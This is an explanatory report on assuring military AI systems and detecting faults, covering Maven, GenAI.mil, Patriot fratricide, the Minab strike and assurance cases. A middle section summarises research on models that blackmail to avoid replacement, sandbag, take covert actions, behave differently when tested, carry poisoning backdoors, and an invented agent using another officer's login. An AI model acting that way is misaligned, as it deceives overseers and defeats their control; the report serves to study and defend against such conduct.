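# How armed forces can assure AI systems and catch the ones that misbehave

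## Military AI, the people who check it, and the case for a wider pool

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that would normally need human intelligence, such as recognising objects in pictures, drafting documents, proposing plans or steering aircraft. An AI system consists of a model (the trained program at its core), its data, software and interface, and the people who use it. Any of these parts can contain a fault, a defect that can make the system give wrong results. Finding faults is partly an engineering problem, but it also depends on who is near the system when it goes wrong and whether they can recognise the problem.

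The US defence department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Officials said the true total was probably higher, EconoTimes reported in *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). A "use" is a scenario in which the department employs AI. It could involve a small team's tool or a platform with a six-figure user base, so the total is a poor measure of how many people depend on the results.

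### Five kinds of military AI

The best-known example of image recognition is Maven, a US programme that began in 2017. Its software finds and identifies objects in imagery and video, and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that "Maven" refers to the whole programme, including its target-recognition models. Maven Smart System is a software platform that uses those models and many other data feeds. The company Palantir is the platform's main integrator.

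The platform belongs to a second kind, decision support, in which software gathers information from many sources and recommends what to do. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an invented but realistic case. Analysts ask for targets in their area. The system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, and each entry comes with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the analyst learns that the target is about to move, they ask for options that need only the aircraft already overhead. The new plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius, so an officer, a commander and a military lawyer must weigh the greater risk to bystanders against the chance that the target escapes. They are deciding between options that the software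 has already selected.

Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Another official quoted in the article said the system had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, which is roughly 340 a day.

Language models, which write text in response to requests, reach far more people. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models that now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. One everyday use is writing reports to Congress, as Hale (2026) noted in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, Harper (2026) reported an official's statement at a conference that 1.7 million of the department's 3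 million personnel had used the portal by September 2026, and that about half a million were using it almost every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly count higher than the 1.7 million total, so the figures are imprecise. On either figure, more than half the department has tried the portal.

A software agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as collecting a week's maintenance records, filling in a form and sending it on. Harper reported that, by an official's count earlier in 2026, staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. An inventory of 378 uses cannot list each of them, and for many, the only person who knows how the agent works may be the clerk or sergeant who made it.

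Uncrewed vehicles turn a model's output directly into movement. The RUC-60, for example, is a Black Hawk helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, and its developers intend it to carry up to 8,000 pounds of cargo. According to a company account republished by Soldier Systems, it flew demonstration missions in 2026 under a remote operator's supervision and landed safely in unprepared areas. These demonstrations fall some way short of routine service.

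The kinds overlap in practice. Maven Smart System contains image recognition, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite reports that it also contains Claude, a commercial language model.

### The offices that oversee it

The US Department of Defense and the Department of War are the same organisation. Its leaders have called it the Department of War since September 2025, and the January 2026 strategy that requires an "AI-first" force uses that name. GAO still uses "Department of Defense".

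Within the department, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads AI policy and adoption. Its head, currently Cameron Stanley, is also known as the CDAO. The office issues guidance on Responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to safe and trustworthy AI, and the armed services and defence agencies have to carry it out and find the people to do so. The office used to report to the deputy secretary, but GAO notes that it has come under the under secretary for research and engineering since August 2025.

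The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983, has a narrower job. It oversees realistic testing of weapon systems, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and reports the results to the secretary and to Congress. GAO is outside the department and audits federal bodies for Congress. Its auditors can read documents and question officials, and they can recommend changes but not order them.

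Britain's nearest equivalent to the CDAO is the Defence AI Centre, which the Ministry of Defence set up in 2022. The Defence Safety Authority regulates safety from inside the ministry, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory advises on testing, and the National Audit Office does for Parliament roughly what GAO does for Congress. NATO has a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which guides members on responsible use, and its own board of auditors. Its Communications and Information Agency buys shared systems, including a NATO version of Maven Smart System in March 2025.

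### One system from requirement to retirement

A military system starts as a requirement, a statement of what its users need. For large US programmes, a committee of senior officers called the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approves the requirement. One branch of Maven went through this process under the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the military and the intelligence services. Writing the requirement and getting it approved took nine months, which the agency equated with more than two years of effort in a statement carried by Defense Daily. At this stage there may be little to inspect except documents. The people reading them are future users and the programme office, which manages the system's money, contract and schedule.

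The next stage is purchase. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to bring Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A contract's terms cover data rights and testing, so they help to determine who may examine the product later. In a separate review of federal AI purchases, GAO found that defence officials were not prepared to collect lessons about such terms because no policy required them to.

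The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the two traditional parts of testing in the US Air Force. The programme office first writes a master plan that sets the thresholds a system must reach. In developmental testing, engineers compare the system with its technical specification and contract. In operational testing, ordinary service personnel use it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, to see whether they can accomplish the mission. A system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes goes to units in the field. This sequence has served aircraft well for seventy years, but the study concludes that it fails for AI.

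Maven departed from the textbook order. The committee cited it as a capability that the Air Force had added to a major programme already in the field, outside the usual acquisition process. The platform has a similar history. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command was already using Maven Smart System by March 2026. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered only that month that it become a programme of record, which means it has its own budget line, overseen by Congress. His memo, which DefenseScoop (2026) described, also moved the system's administration and oversight from NGA to a new programme office within the CDAO. The role of authorising official, the person who decides whether a system may run on the department's networks, passed to the under secretary for research and engineering. Tens of thousands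 of people already relied on the platform when the new programme office took charge of it.

Meanwhile, the Marine Corps opened the Maven platform to all its commands in October 2026, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. U.S. Army instructors at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, have been bringing it into officer education.

A fielded model then needs updates far more often than a tank does. The National Academies committee describes a cycle in which someone must detect that the model's behaviour has departed from what they expected, retrieve the data that caused the departure, retrain the model on it, and test the new version under both the old and new conditions. This works only if the aircraft or vehicle records the right data and can send it home, which is hard for a unit at the front with a poor connection. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounted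 that Maven's developers worked in similar cycles early on, repeatedly labelling data, building models and taking in comments from users, who tested each prototype. Because of these updates, the operator may have a later version than the one described in the test report.

Maven Smart System has not yet been retired. It has replaced numerous older tools for analysing military data, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*.

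Over this life, people in six roles may look at the system, and none of them sees all of it.

| Who | When | What they can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | From first prototype through every update | Code, training data and the model, unless another company supplies the model |
| Programme office | From requirement to retirement | The contract, the test plan and results, and whatever else the contract allows |
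| Tester | Before fielding, and again after major updates | The system's behaviour under conditions the tester has chosen |
| Commander | In use | Recommendations, and what staff say about them |
| Operator | In use, often daily | Single outputs, sometimes beside the image or document behind them |
| Auditor | At any stage, usually afterwards | Records, interviews and surveys |

The people who know the system best are mostly elsewhere once it enters service, and no one can assume that monitoring tools take their place. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each, and three did not know whether the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, EconoTimes reported. GAO cautioned that these ten cases do not represent all 378.

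### The argument for a wider pool

If commanders and operators are the ones present when a system goes wrong, one response is to make them better at noticing. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Some faults show only in use.
2. Specialists are too few to be present where those faults show.
3. Other staff can recognise the faults, given training and tools.
4. What those staff report gets corrected.

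The conclusion is that armed forces should give many more of their staff the training, tools and working time to detect AI faults, and somewhere to report them. These staff would supplement the specialists, not replace them.

The first premise is that at least some faults will appear only after a system is fielded. If testing could find them all, there would be no reason to look beyond the test range. The National Academies committee called it a certainty that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. Its simplest example is a model that mislabels an object because its training data contained none. A tester who also lacks pictures of that object will not catch the error, so the first person who could is whoever is looking at the screen when the object appears.

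The second premise depends on how many specialists there are compared with the places and hours in which people use AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026. Specialists also work in many other offices, but their number is hard to determine because the department has yet to finish defining and identifying its AI workforce, a gap that GAO still listed as open in September 2025.

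The third premise concerns people whose expertise is not in AI, such as the imagery analyst who knows what a fuel truck looks like or the supply clerk who knows that a unit of 200 does not need 9,000 tyres. They may be able to see that an answer is wrong without knowing why the model gave it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that operators, commanders and technical staff all learn how decision-support systems fail and how to limit the damage. The premise requires somewhat more, because a person can know in general that such systems fail and still miss a particular failure.

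The last premise is that the organisation gets a report to someone who can find the cause and has the authority and contract terms to get it fixed, then gets the corrected version back to the unit. Maven's early cycles of user feedback are a model of how this could work.

All four premises have to hold at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 faults appear in front of ordinary users in a year. The users recognise 40 of them and report 20, and the programme offices correct ten. Better training might raise the 40 to 80, but if the offices can still handle only ten corrections a year, the only change will be a longer queue. The premises are factual, so the recommendation also depends on an unstated judgement that the corrections are worth the training, false alarms and hours away from other duties.

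## Faults, failures and misbehaviour

People commonly use "AI failure" for both a wrong map and a program that hides what it has done. Separate terms are useful because different people are in a position to catch each one.

A fault is a defect in the system, while a failure is an occasion when the system does not do what its users need. Misuse is using a system for a purpose, or under conditions, that its owners did not approve. Misbehaviour is when a system with no broken components pursues something other than what its users intended. "Pursues" means only that the system's actions keep favouring some result across different situations, and does not imply feelings or awareness.

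Faults, failures, misuse and misbehaviour can each occur alone. Suppose a system plans routes for army lorries. Its map still shows a bridge that a flood washed away last spring, but no convoy has needed that road, so the system has a fault but has not yet failed. If the map is correct but a landslide blocks the road an hour after a convoy sets off, the convoy arrives late, which is a failure without a fault. If a transport officer uses the lorry planner to route 60-tonne tanks and every bridge holds, that is misuse without harm. Finally, suppose a software agent that needs clearance for a route uses another officer's login to approve its own request, and the convoy arrives on time. The agent misbehaved, even though every part worked and the users got what they needed.

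Faults and misbehaviour can overlap. A model that has learned the wrong aim is in some sense defective, and an engineer could reasonably call that a fault. A separate word is useful because engineers usually look for faults by comparing each part with its specification, and in this case every part might pass.

### Data, sensors and training

Software that works perfectly can still produce a wrong answer if its data is stale or incorrect. For example, it may correctly process a record that was true when someone last checked it but no longer is. The result looks ordinary, so the user may not notice anything odd. The user has a fair chance of catching the error if the interface displays the record's date or if they have a recent photograph to compare.

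An image-recognition model that meets something unlike its training examples will often still pick one of the labels it knows, sometimes with high confidence. The input may be unfamiliar because the world has changed since the developers collected the examples (drift), or because the case is so rare that they never collected one. CSIS's *Help Wanted* calls these rare cases edge cases and warns that they are often the most dangerous. An operator may see a plainly wrong label, such as "truck" on a haystack, or a detector that reports nothing over ground where there are obviously vehicles.

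The same essay has an example that is harder to classify. An accurate algorithm for finding enemy tanks was trained on data about Russian tanks, but in this operation a member of the US coalition also drives Russian tanks. The model may label every tank correctly, and the mistake is to treat "Russian tank" as "enemy", so if commanders use the model here anyway, "misuse" is the better word. A tester with a large set of excellent tank pictures could miss this problem, but a soldier who knows what the allies drive can catch it without knowing anything about AI.

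An enemy can also deceive a system's sensors with decoys or false signals during an operation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list spoofed sensor data among the ways an adversary could make a decision aid misidentify a target. The model does not change, and its outputs return to normal when the false signals stop. The operator sees a convincing target, but can notice that a second sensor does not pick it up if one is available and there is time to check it.

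Poisoning happens earlier, when the adversary plants corrupt examples in the training data and the defect becomes part of the model. In a 2025 experiment with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make language models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The number barely rose with model size. Gibberish is easy to spot, so a competent enemy would choose something subtler. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a model that behaves normally in testing and then targets allied forces when a trigger appears. They cite research in which such hidden behaviour survived standard safety measures, including attempts by testers to provoke it.

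A poisoned model works correctly on every input its user is likely to try until the trigger appears, so the user sees nothing wrong. CSIS uses "poisoned data" for an adversary's manipulation of data in general, but poisoning is worth distinguishing from deception in the field because another sensor may expose a decoy, whereas a poisoned model probably needs replacing or retraining.

### Objectives that miss the point

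Developers train many systems by scoring their outputs, but the score is only a stand-in for what users want. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a decision aid that learns to prefer low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Suppose developers reward the aid for each target that analysts later confirm. A parked lorry is easier to confirm than a missile launcher under camouflage, so the aid is rewarded more often for choosing lorries and learns to rank them higher.

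An operator looking at that list would find a real lorry at every entry. The list is wrong because it leaves out launchers, which a person can notice only if they know from another source that launchers are there, or if someone compares hundreds of lists with what the unit later found. In the terms used here, the scoring rule is the fault and the skewed ranking is the misbehaviour.

A sound objective can also fail in new conditions. In another of the memo's examples, developers reward decisions that agree with existing doctrine, and the system is then used against an enemy who fights irregularly. The system's advice may look reassuringly familiar to officers who learned the same doctrine.

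### When machine and crew do not fit

A system includes its users, so the fit between machine and crew can be defective even when each would pass inspection alone. The best-known case is the Patriot air-defence system. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Patriot's software followed fixed rules and had not learned from examples, so it was not AI in the current sense. But its crews had the same job as many AI operators now, accepting or rejecting a machine's classification in very little time.

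A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, established most of what happened to the Tornado. The jet's flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The battery sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The board listed the condition of the Tornado's own equipment as a contributing factor. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on generic threats and did little to help them recognise a false alarm. The battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

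In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, said that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That made sense against a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq there were few missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to affect at least one coalition aircraft.

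The criteria were therefore faulty, and the aircraft probably had a fault too. The crew did not obviously misuse the system, since they fired after the target met the criteria they had been taught, and the software did only what its designers had written it to do. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, may have played a part, but the crew saw the symbol for an incoming missile and had very little evidence to the contrary.

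The US Navy's drone-boat accidents are harder to judge because little of the information about them is official. According to Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), an autonomous boat stalled during a test off California in July 2025. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it. Rescuers got the support boat's captain out of the water.

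Videos confirm the collision, and four people described the capsizing, but the explanation for the accidents comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge. That person told Reuters that both resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment. The Pentagon's innovation unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The pause does not establish that L3Harris's software was to blame, and the company stood behind its product.

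If the unnamed person is right, the likely fault lies in a connection between products from different companies, each of which might work well alone. Nothing in the account suggests misbehaviour. "Human error" could mean misuse or a slip. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, describes the accidents as "AI-related malfunctions" and leaves out the human error. A count of AI incidents based on such entries would be higher than the evidence supports. Everyone nearby could see that the boats had gone wrong, but learning why would have required the messages that passed between the two sets of software.

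### Frontier models with aims of their own

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, can misbehave in a way that older military software could not. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) use "misalignment" to mean that a model's goals, and so its behaviour, depart from what humans intended. They use "scheming" to mean that a model pursues such goals while hiding them or hiding what it can do. They want defence testers to look for forms of scheming such as sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, and lying about actions the model has taken.

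A model may follow its developer's rules faithfully and still work against its military user. Pistillo and Stix point out that a developer's rule about protecting privacy could conflict with a request for help with intelligence gathering. If the model openly refuses, the user at least knows that it won't help. If it does a worse job without saying so, or reports the request to someone outside, the user has a system that misbehaves, even though its developer might consider it well aligned.

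Models have behaved this way in experiments. In 2025 Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm. Each model had access to the firm's email, where it learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a real office. The experiment does show that a model can take a harmful step that no user asked for.

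The same study contains some of the clearest evidence on how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether its situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a related effect later that year. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, in 13% of their tests, and special training cut this to 0.4%. But the trained model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test more often, and covert actions became more frequent when the researchers made the model less aware of testing. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

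These are laboratory results, from models that their makers have since replaced. Pistillo and Stix write that scheming in the models of 2025 may not pose an imminent danger, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways say only that the failures they list could plausibly affect military systems. An armed force buying a frontier model should still take these failures seriously, because an ordinary user would probably see little sign of them. A sandbagged answer looks like the work of a mediocre model, and an agent's false report of its actions looks like any other report unless someone compares it with a log of the commands it ran.

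Suppose a border post is under fire and a decision aid recommends escalating by striking the enemy headquarters 80 kilometres behind the line. The plan might be right. It might also result from an objective that counts the next day's losses but ignores the political consequences over the following month, which is how Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain the risk. Or the model may tend to favour force whatever its instructions. One recommendation is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

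Repeated simulations can help reveal misbehaviour. Payne, a scholar at King's College London, set three commercial models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever surrendered. A deadline made one of the models, GPT-5.2, far more aggressive than it had been in open-ended games. This change is more telling than the 95% figure because it compares the model with itself. The 95% figure would be more informative if human players had played the same games, since anyone may act more boldly in a simulated crisis where nobody dies. An officer using such an aid would see a fluent case for one option. They could reject it, perhaps rightly, as a bad plan without learning that the model makes the same case whenever it faces a deadline.

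### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children. People have since described the strike both as an AI disaster and as an ordinary human error, and the public evidence partly supports both descriptions.

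The best-supported part concerns the data. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that still labelled the building as military. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. The newspaper's own study of satellite images showed that a fence had separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016, and that the school had later gained a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The record had therefore been wrong, or at least badly in need of checking, for nine years or more. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the outline of the preliminary finding with two sources of its own.

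The UN mission publicly concluded in September that the attack was indiscriminate and resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target, as Rona (2026) summarises it in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*. Rona thought the mission could have argued its war-crimes case more convincingly. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, had made a similar point about verification, telling The Intercept (2026) that old imagery is common and is only the start of a targeter's work.

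AI's role in the school strike remains an allegation. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said Maven Smart System helped to identify priority targets in the campaign as a whole. Investigators looked at whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame for the school strike, and officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. In October, however, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the internal review said that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff had trusted the software too much. As of 23 October, the defence department had not published its findings. The AI Incident Database lists the strike as *Incident 1492*,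 with the words "purportedly" and "reportedly" in the title.

The March and October accounts can both be true. Software that ranks targets from a database will pass on a wrong label, and it may do so faster than people can check. If that happened here, the original fault was the stale record, and Maven processed it roughly as its designers intended. None of these accounts describes an AI system with an aim of its own.

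Other allegations concern people who did notice the fault. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets was severely out of date, to supply targets quickly. In a 2026 letter, Senator Kaine's office asks why the department ignored an analyst's concerns, and why the school stayed on the target list for years after US intelligence had warned that it should come off. If these allegations are correct, someone detected the fault and the database flagged the age of the data, but neither was enough to get the school taken off the list.

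### Who is placed to notice

The table gives judgements based on how each problem arises, not measured detection rates. Operators are most likely to catch the problems near the top, where a recent photograph or a second sensor may expose the error. Evidence of the problems lower down tends to be spread over many outputs or to sit in logs that operators never open. A larger pool of trained operators would catch few of those problems directly, but their reports of odd results could help a monitoring team decide where to look.

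| What goes wrong | Developer | Tester | Monitoring team | Operator | Nobody without special tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale or wrong data | Rarely, if the user supplies the records | Only if the test uses live records | Yes, if records carry dates | Yes, with a recent image or local knowledge | No |
| Unfamiliar conditions | After users send data back | Only for conditions in the test | Often, if inputs or error rates shift | Often, if they know the object or the place | No |
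| Enemy deception of sensors | Rarely | For known tricks | If sensors disagree | Sometimes, with a second sensor | For the subtlest tricks |
| Poor fit between machine and crew | Seldom | Yes, with ordinary crews under time pressure | From near misses | In part, though it may feel normal | No |
| Badly chosen objective | Yes, by reviewing what training rewards | Yes, with realistic missions | Over many outputs | Seldom from one output | No |
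| Bias towards escalation | Yes, with repeated simulations | Yes, by varying deadlines and stakes | Over many recommendations | Can reject a plan, but not see the pattern | No |
| Poisoned training data | If they check where the data came from | Only if they hit on the trigger | After the trigger appears | After the trigger appears, as an odd error | Usually, until the trigger appears |
| Unintended aim that the model conceals | Sometimes, from its written reasoning | Sometimes, in purpose-built scenarios | If logs record every action | Rarely | Often |
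| Different conduct under test | Sometimes, from its written reasoning | With difficulty | By comparing use with test results | No, since they see only one side | Usually |

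## Assurance: claims, arguments and evidence

The developer, the tester and the operator each hold part of the evidence about a system. Before a commander relies on the system, someone has to combine this evidence and decide whether it justifies using the system for the job at hand. Assurance means grounds for justified confidence that a system will do what someone claims, in the stated conditions of use. Most of that wording comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, an international standard that Stroud (2026) quotes in slides for the security company NCC Group. According to a note in the standard, assurance is always about a claim. "This software is assured" is therefore incomplete, like "this bridge is strong enough", until the speaker adds what it is for.

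### Testing, certificates, law and trust

Testing supplies evidence for assurance but is not the same thing. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from Britain's defence laboratory, describes a test as a check of one function against a pass mark, and an evaluation as an overall judgement based on many tests and trial use. Suppose that in a test, an AI aid finds 930 of the 1,000 vehicles in a set of pictures. Expecting the same result next month, over other roads and with tired analysts, requires an argument that the pictures resemble next month's work. Dstl points out that even a good argument gives no guarantee.

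Certification is a decision by an authorised body that a system meets a published standard. The body may base that decision on an assurance case, a written argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes this approach for autonomous machinery. Unlike the certificate, which records only that the system passed, the case gives the reasons it passed and the limits within which that result holds.

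Compliance means following the rules that apply, but a programme office can complete every required form for an aid that misses half the vehicles. In a legal review, lawyers assess whether a particular use would be lawful. An accurate aid can be used in an unlawful attack, and errors by the aid can make a lawful use go wrong. The lawyers depend on the engineers' evidence, because they can hardly judge whether an attack distinguishes soldiers from civilians without knowing how often the aid mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

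Trust is a state of mind, and people can have too much or too little of it. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, describe users who trust automation blindly and others who reject its advice outright. The Patriot crews' training had encouraged too much trust.

### Confidence for a stated use

Browne and Bailey use "justified confidence" to mean trust based on test results from a range of conditions, including those in which the system does badly. A vision model trained mostly on desert images may struggle in jungle, so a single accuracy figure means little unless the terrain is also reported. Browne and Bailey say that whether a 5% error rate is tolerable depends on whether the system controls a weapon or only makes recommendations.

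Engineers call the conditions for which they designed a system its operational design domain. For an image-recognition aid, the domain might cover the camera, altitude, light, season and terrain. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) builds its AI policy around this idea in its directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). According to the directive, nobody can expect an AI system to be reliable outside its domain or guarantee that it will make no errors inside it.

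How much evidence is enough depends on how heavily people will rely on the system. Dstl adds that it depends on how many copies are in use and for how long. An aid that wrongly marks one image in 1,000 will make about two errors a week for a team that looks at 2,000 images a week, and about 200 for a headquarters that looks at 200,000. Evidence that satisfied the team may not be enough for the headquarters, even though both use the same software.

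### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case starts from a top claim, which states what the system will do, for whom and in what conditions. The people writing the case break this into sub-claims that are easier to check. They support each sub-claim with evidence, such as test results or records of where the data came from, and an argument for why the evidence supports it. They also list their assumptions. The case should include defeaters, which are doubts that would defeat it if they turned out to be right. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for all these elements for Dstl, including one for a sensor that uses machine learning and one for a system that changes over time.

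A safety case is an assurance case whose top claim is that a system is acceptably safe. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* defines it as a case for "a given application in a given operating environment". The manual distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, a document that summarises the argument at one point in time.

Stroud quotes a standard under which an argument is valid only if the truth of all its premises implies the truth of its conclusion. This is demanding when a top claim depends on several sub-claims. A reviewer who is 95% sure of each of five independent sub-claims should be only about 77% sure that all five hold (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

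AI makes some of the links harder to draw. In ordinary software, engineers can usually trace a broad requirement to more precise ones and then to the code that implements them. A model that has learned to recognise lorries has no line of code defining what a lorry looks like. The training pictures partly define it, so Dstl treats them as a partial statement of the requirements, and engineers making the case for such a model have to examine the data as closely as they examined the design in older cases.

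### A worked case: marking vehicles for an analyst

Suppose a brigade's analysts watch drone images of a dry, open border region, and an AI aid draws a box around each military vehicle it finds. The example and its numbers are invented. The top claim is that in daylight over this region, with the brigade's current drone, analysts using the aid will find at least 90% of the military vehicles in view, and more than they would find without it.

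| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test images resemble what the analysts will see | A separate team's images of the region in summer and winter | The enemy keeps the same vehicles and camouflage | All the images show the same two roads |
| The model marks at least 90% of every important type of vehicle | Results on images that the developer never had | The labels on those images are right | A good average hides a rare type that the model misses |
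| Analysts reject most false marks and still look outside the boxes | A trial of the same analysts with and without the aid | The trial was as busy as a real shift | Analysts stop searching the unmarked parts of the image |
| The aid warns analysts when an image falls outside the stated conditions | Trials with fog, dusk and a different camera | These are the conditions most likely to occur | Snow produces no warning |
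| The version in use is the version that the team tested | Version records and a check after each update | The supplier announces every change | The supplier updates the model remotely without notice |

Several of these entries follow JSP 936. MOD requires three separate sets of data: one to train the model, one for the developers' own tests, and one for a different team to verify the result. The data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Balance matters because an average can hide failures on rare objects. If the test images contain 1,000 vehicles and only 20 are missile launchers, the aid could miss every launcher, find 950 of the other 980 vehicles, and still score 95%. The testers cannot work out how many launchers they need in the sample until the claim names launchers separately.

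Now the brigade moves to a forested region and takes the aid with it. The model and its results on the old images haven't changed, but the claim that those images resemble what the analysts will see no longer holds, so the results don't support any conclusion about the new region. The analyst trial is also somewhat weaker evidence, because searching for vehicles half hidden under trees is different work. The aid may do well in the forest, and it hasn't yet made a mistake there, but nobody has grounds for confidence in it until somebody collects and labels forest images and tests it on them.

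An analyst can notice this without knowing anything about AI, provided they have seen the words "dry, open border region" in the top claim. People on the spot might likewise find that any of the assumptions in the table is false, for example because they encounter a new kind of camouflage or a winter with more snow than the testers had planned for. They are the people best placed to see that the assurance case no longer holds, but it can't help them if it stays in the programme office's files.

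Suppose instead that the brigade stays where it is and the supplier replaces the model. The claim about the images still holds because the region looks the same, provided the supplier did not train the new model on them. But the claim about the model's performance fails, because all the results came from the old model. MOD requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, since retraining can make a model lose an ability it had. The new model might find only 12 of the 20 launchers where the old one found 18, yet anyone comparing the totals would approve the update because the new model found 960 of the 1,000 vehicles, up from 930.

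Testers also need to repeat the trial with analysts. The analysts may have learned that the old model overlooked vehicles under nets and started checking nets themselves, but the new model will miss different things. Even so, retesting after a change of model is usually less work than retesting after the brigade moves, because the testers already have suitable images and can run the new version on them in an afternoon.

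### JSP 936 and the people it makes responsible

The public version of JSP 936 is version 1.1, from November 2024. It covers uses of AI ranging from target recognition to language models in personnel work, but excludes search engines and low-risk office tools. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for good practice. Project teams must define the operating context, set performance targets for it and show that the system meets them, with more confidence where failure would do more harm. Once the system is in use, they must monitor its performance and whether its surroundings are still within the approved domain. Where an AI system supports important or risky decisions, an expert in the subject should make additional checks on its output. For the vehicle aid, that could be an experienced imagery analyst with no experience of training models.

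Safety risks from AI also go into a system's wider safety case. MOD's current general rules on safety risk and safety cases are in *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), which it updated in September.

Projects with higher ethical risk need more senior approval. The organisation running the project can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a defence-wide body such as the investment committee, and severe or critical ones go to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The rating measures the risk that remains if safeguards work as intended. If one safeguard is that an analyst will check, the project gets a lower rating and perhaps a more junior approver, so somebody should test the analyst's ability to check before the rating relies on it.

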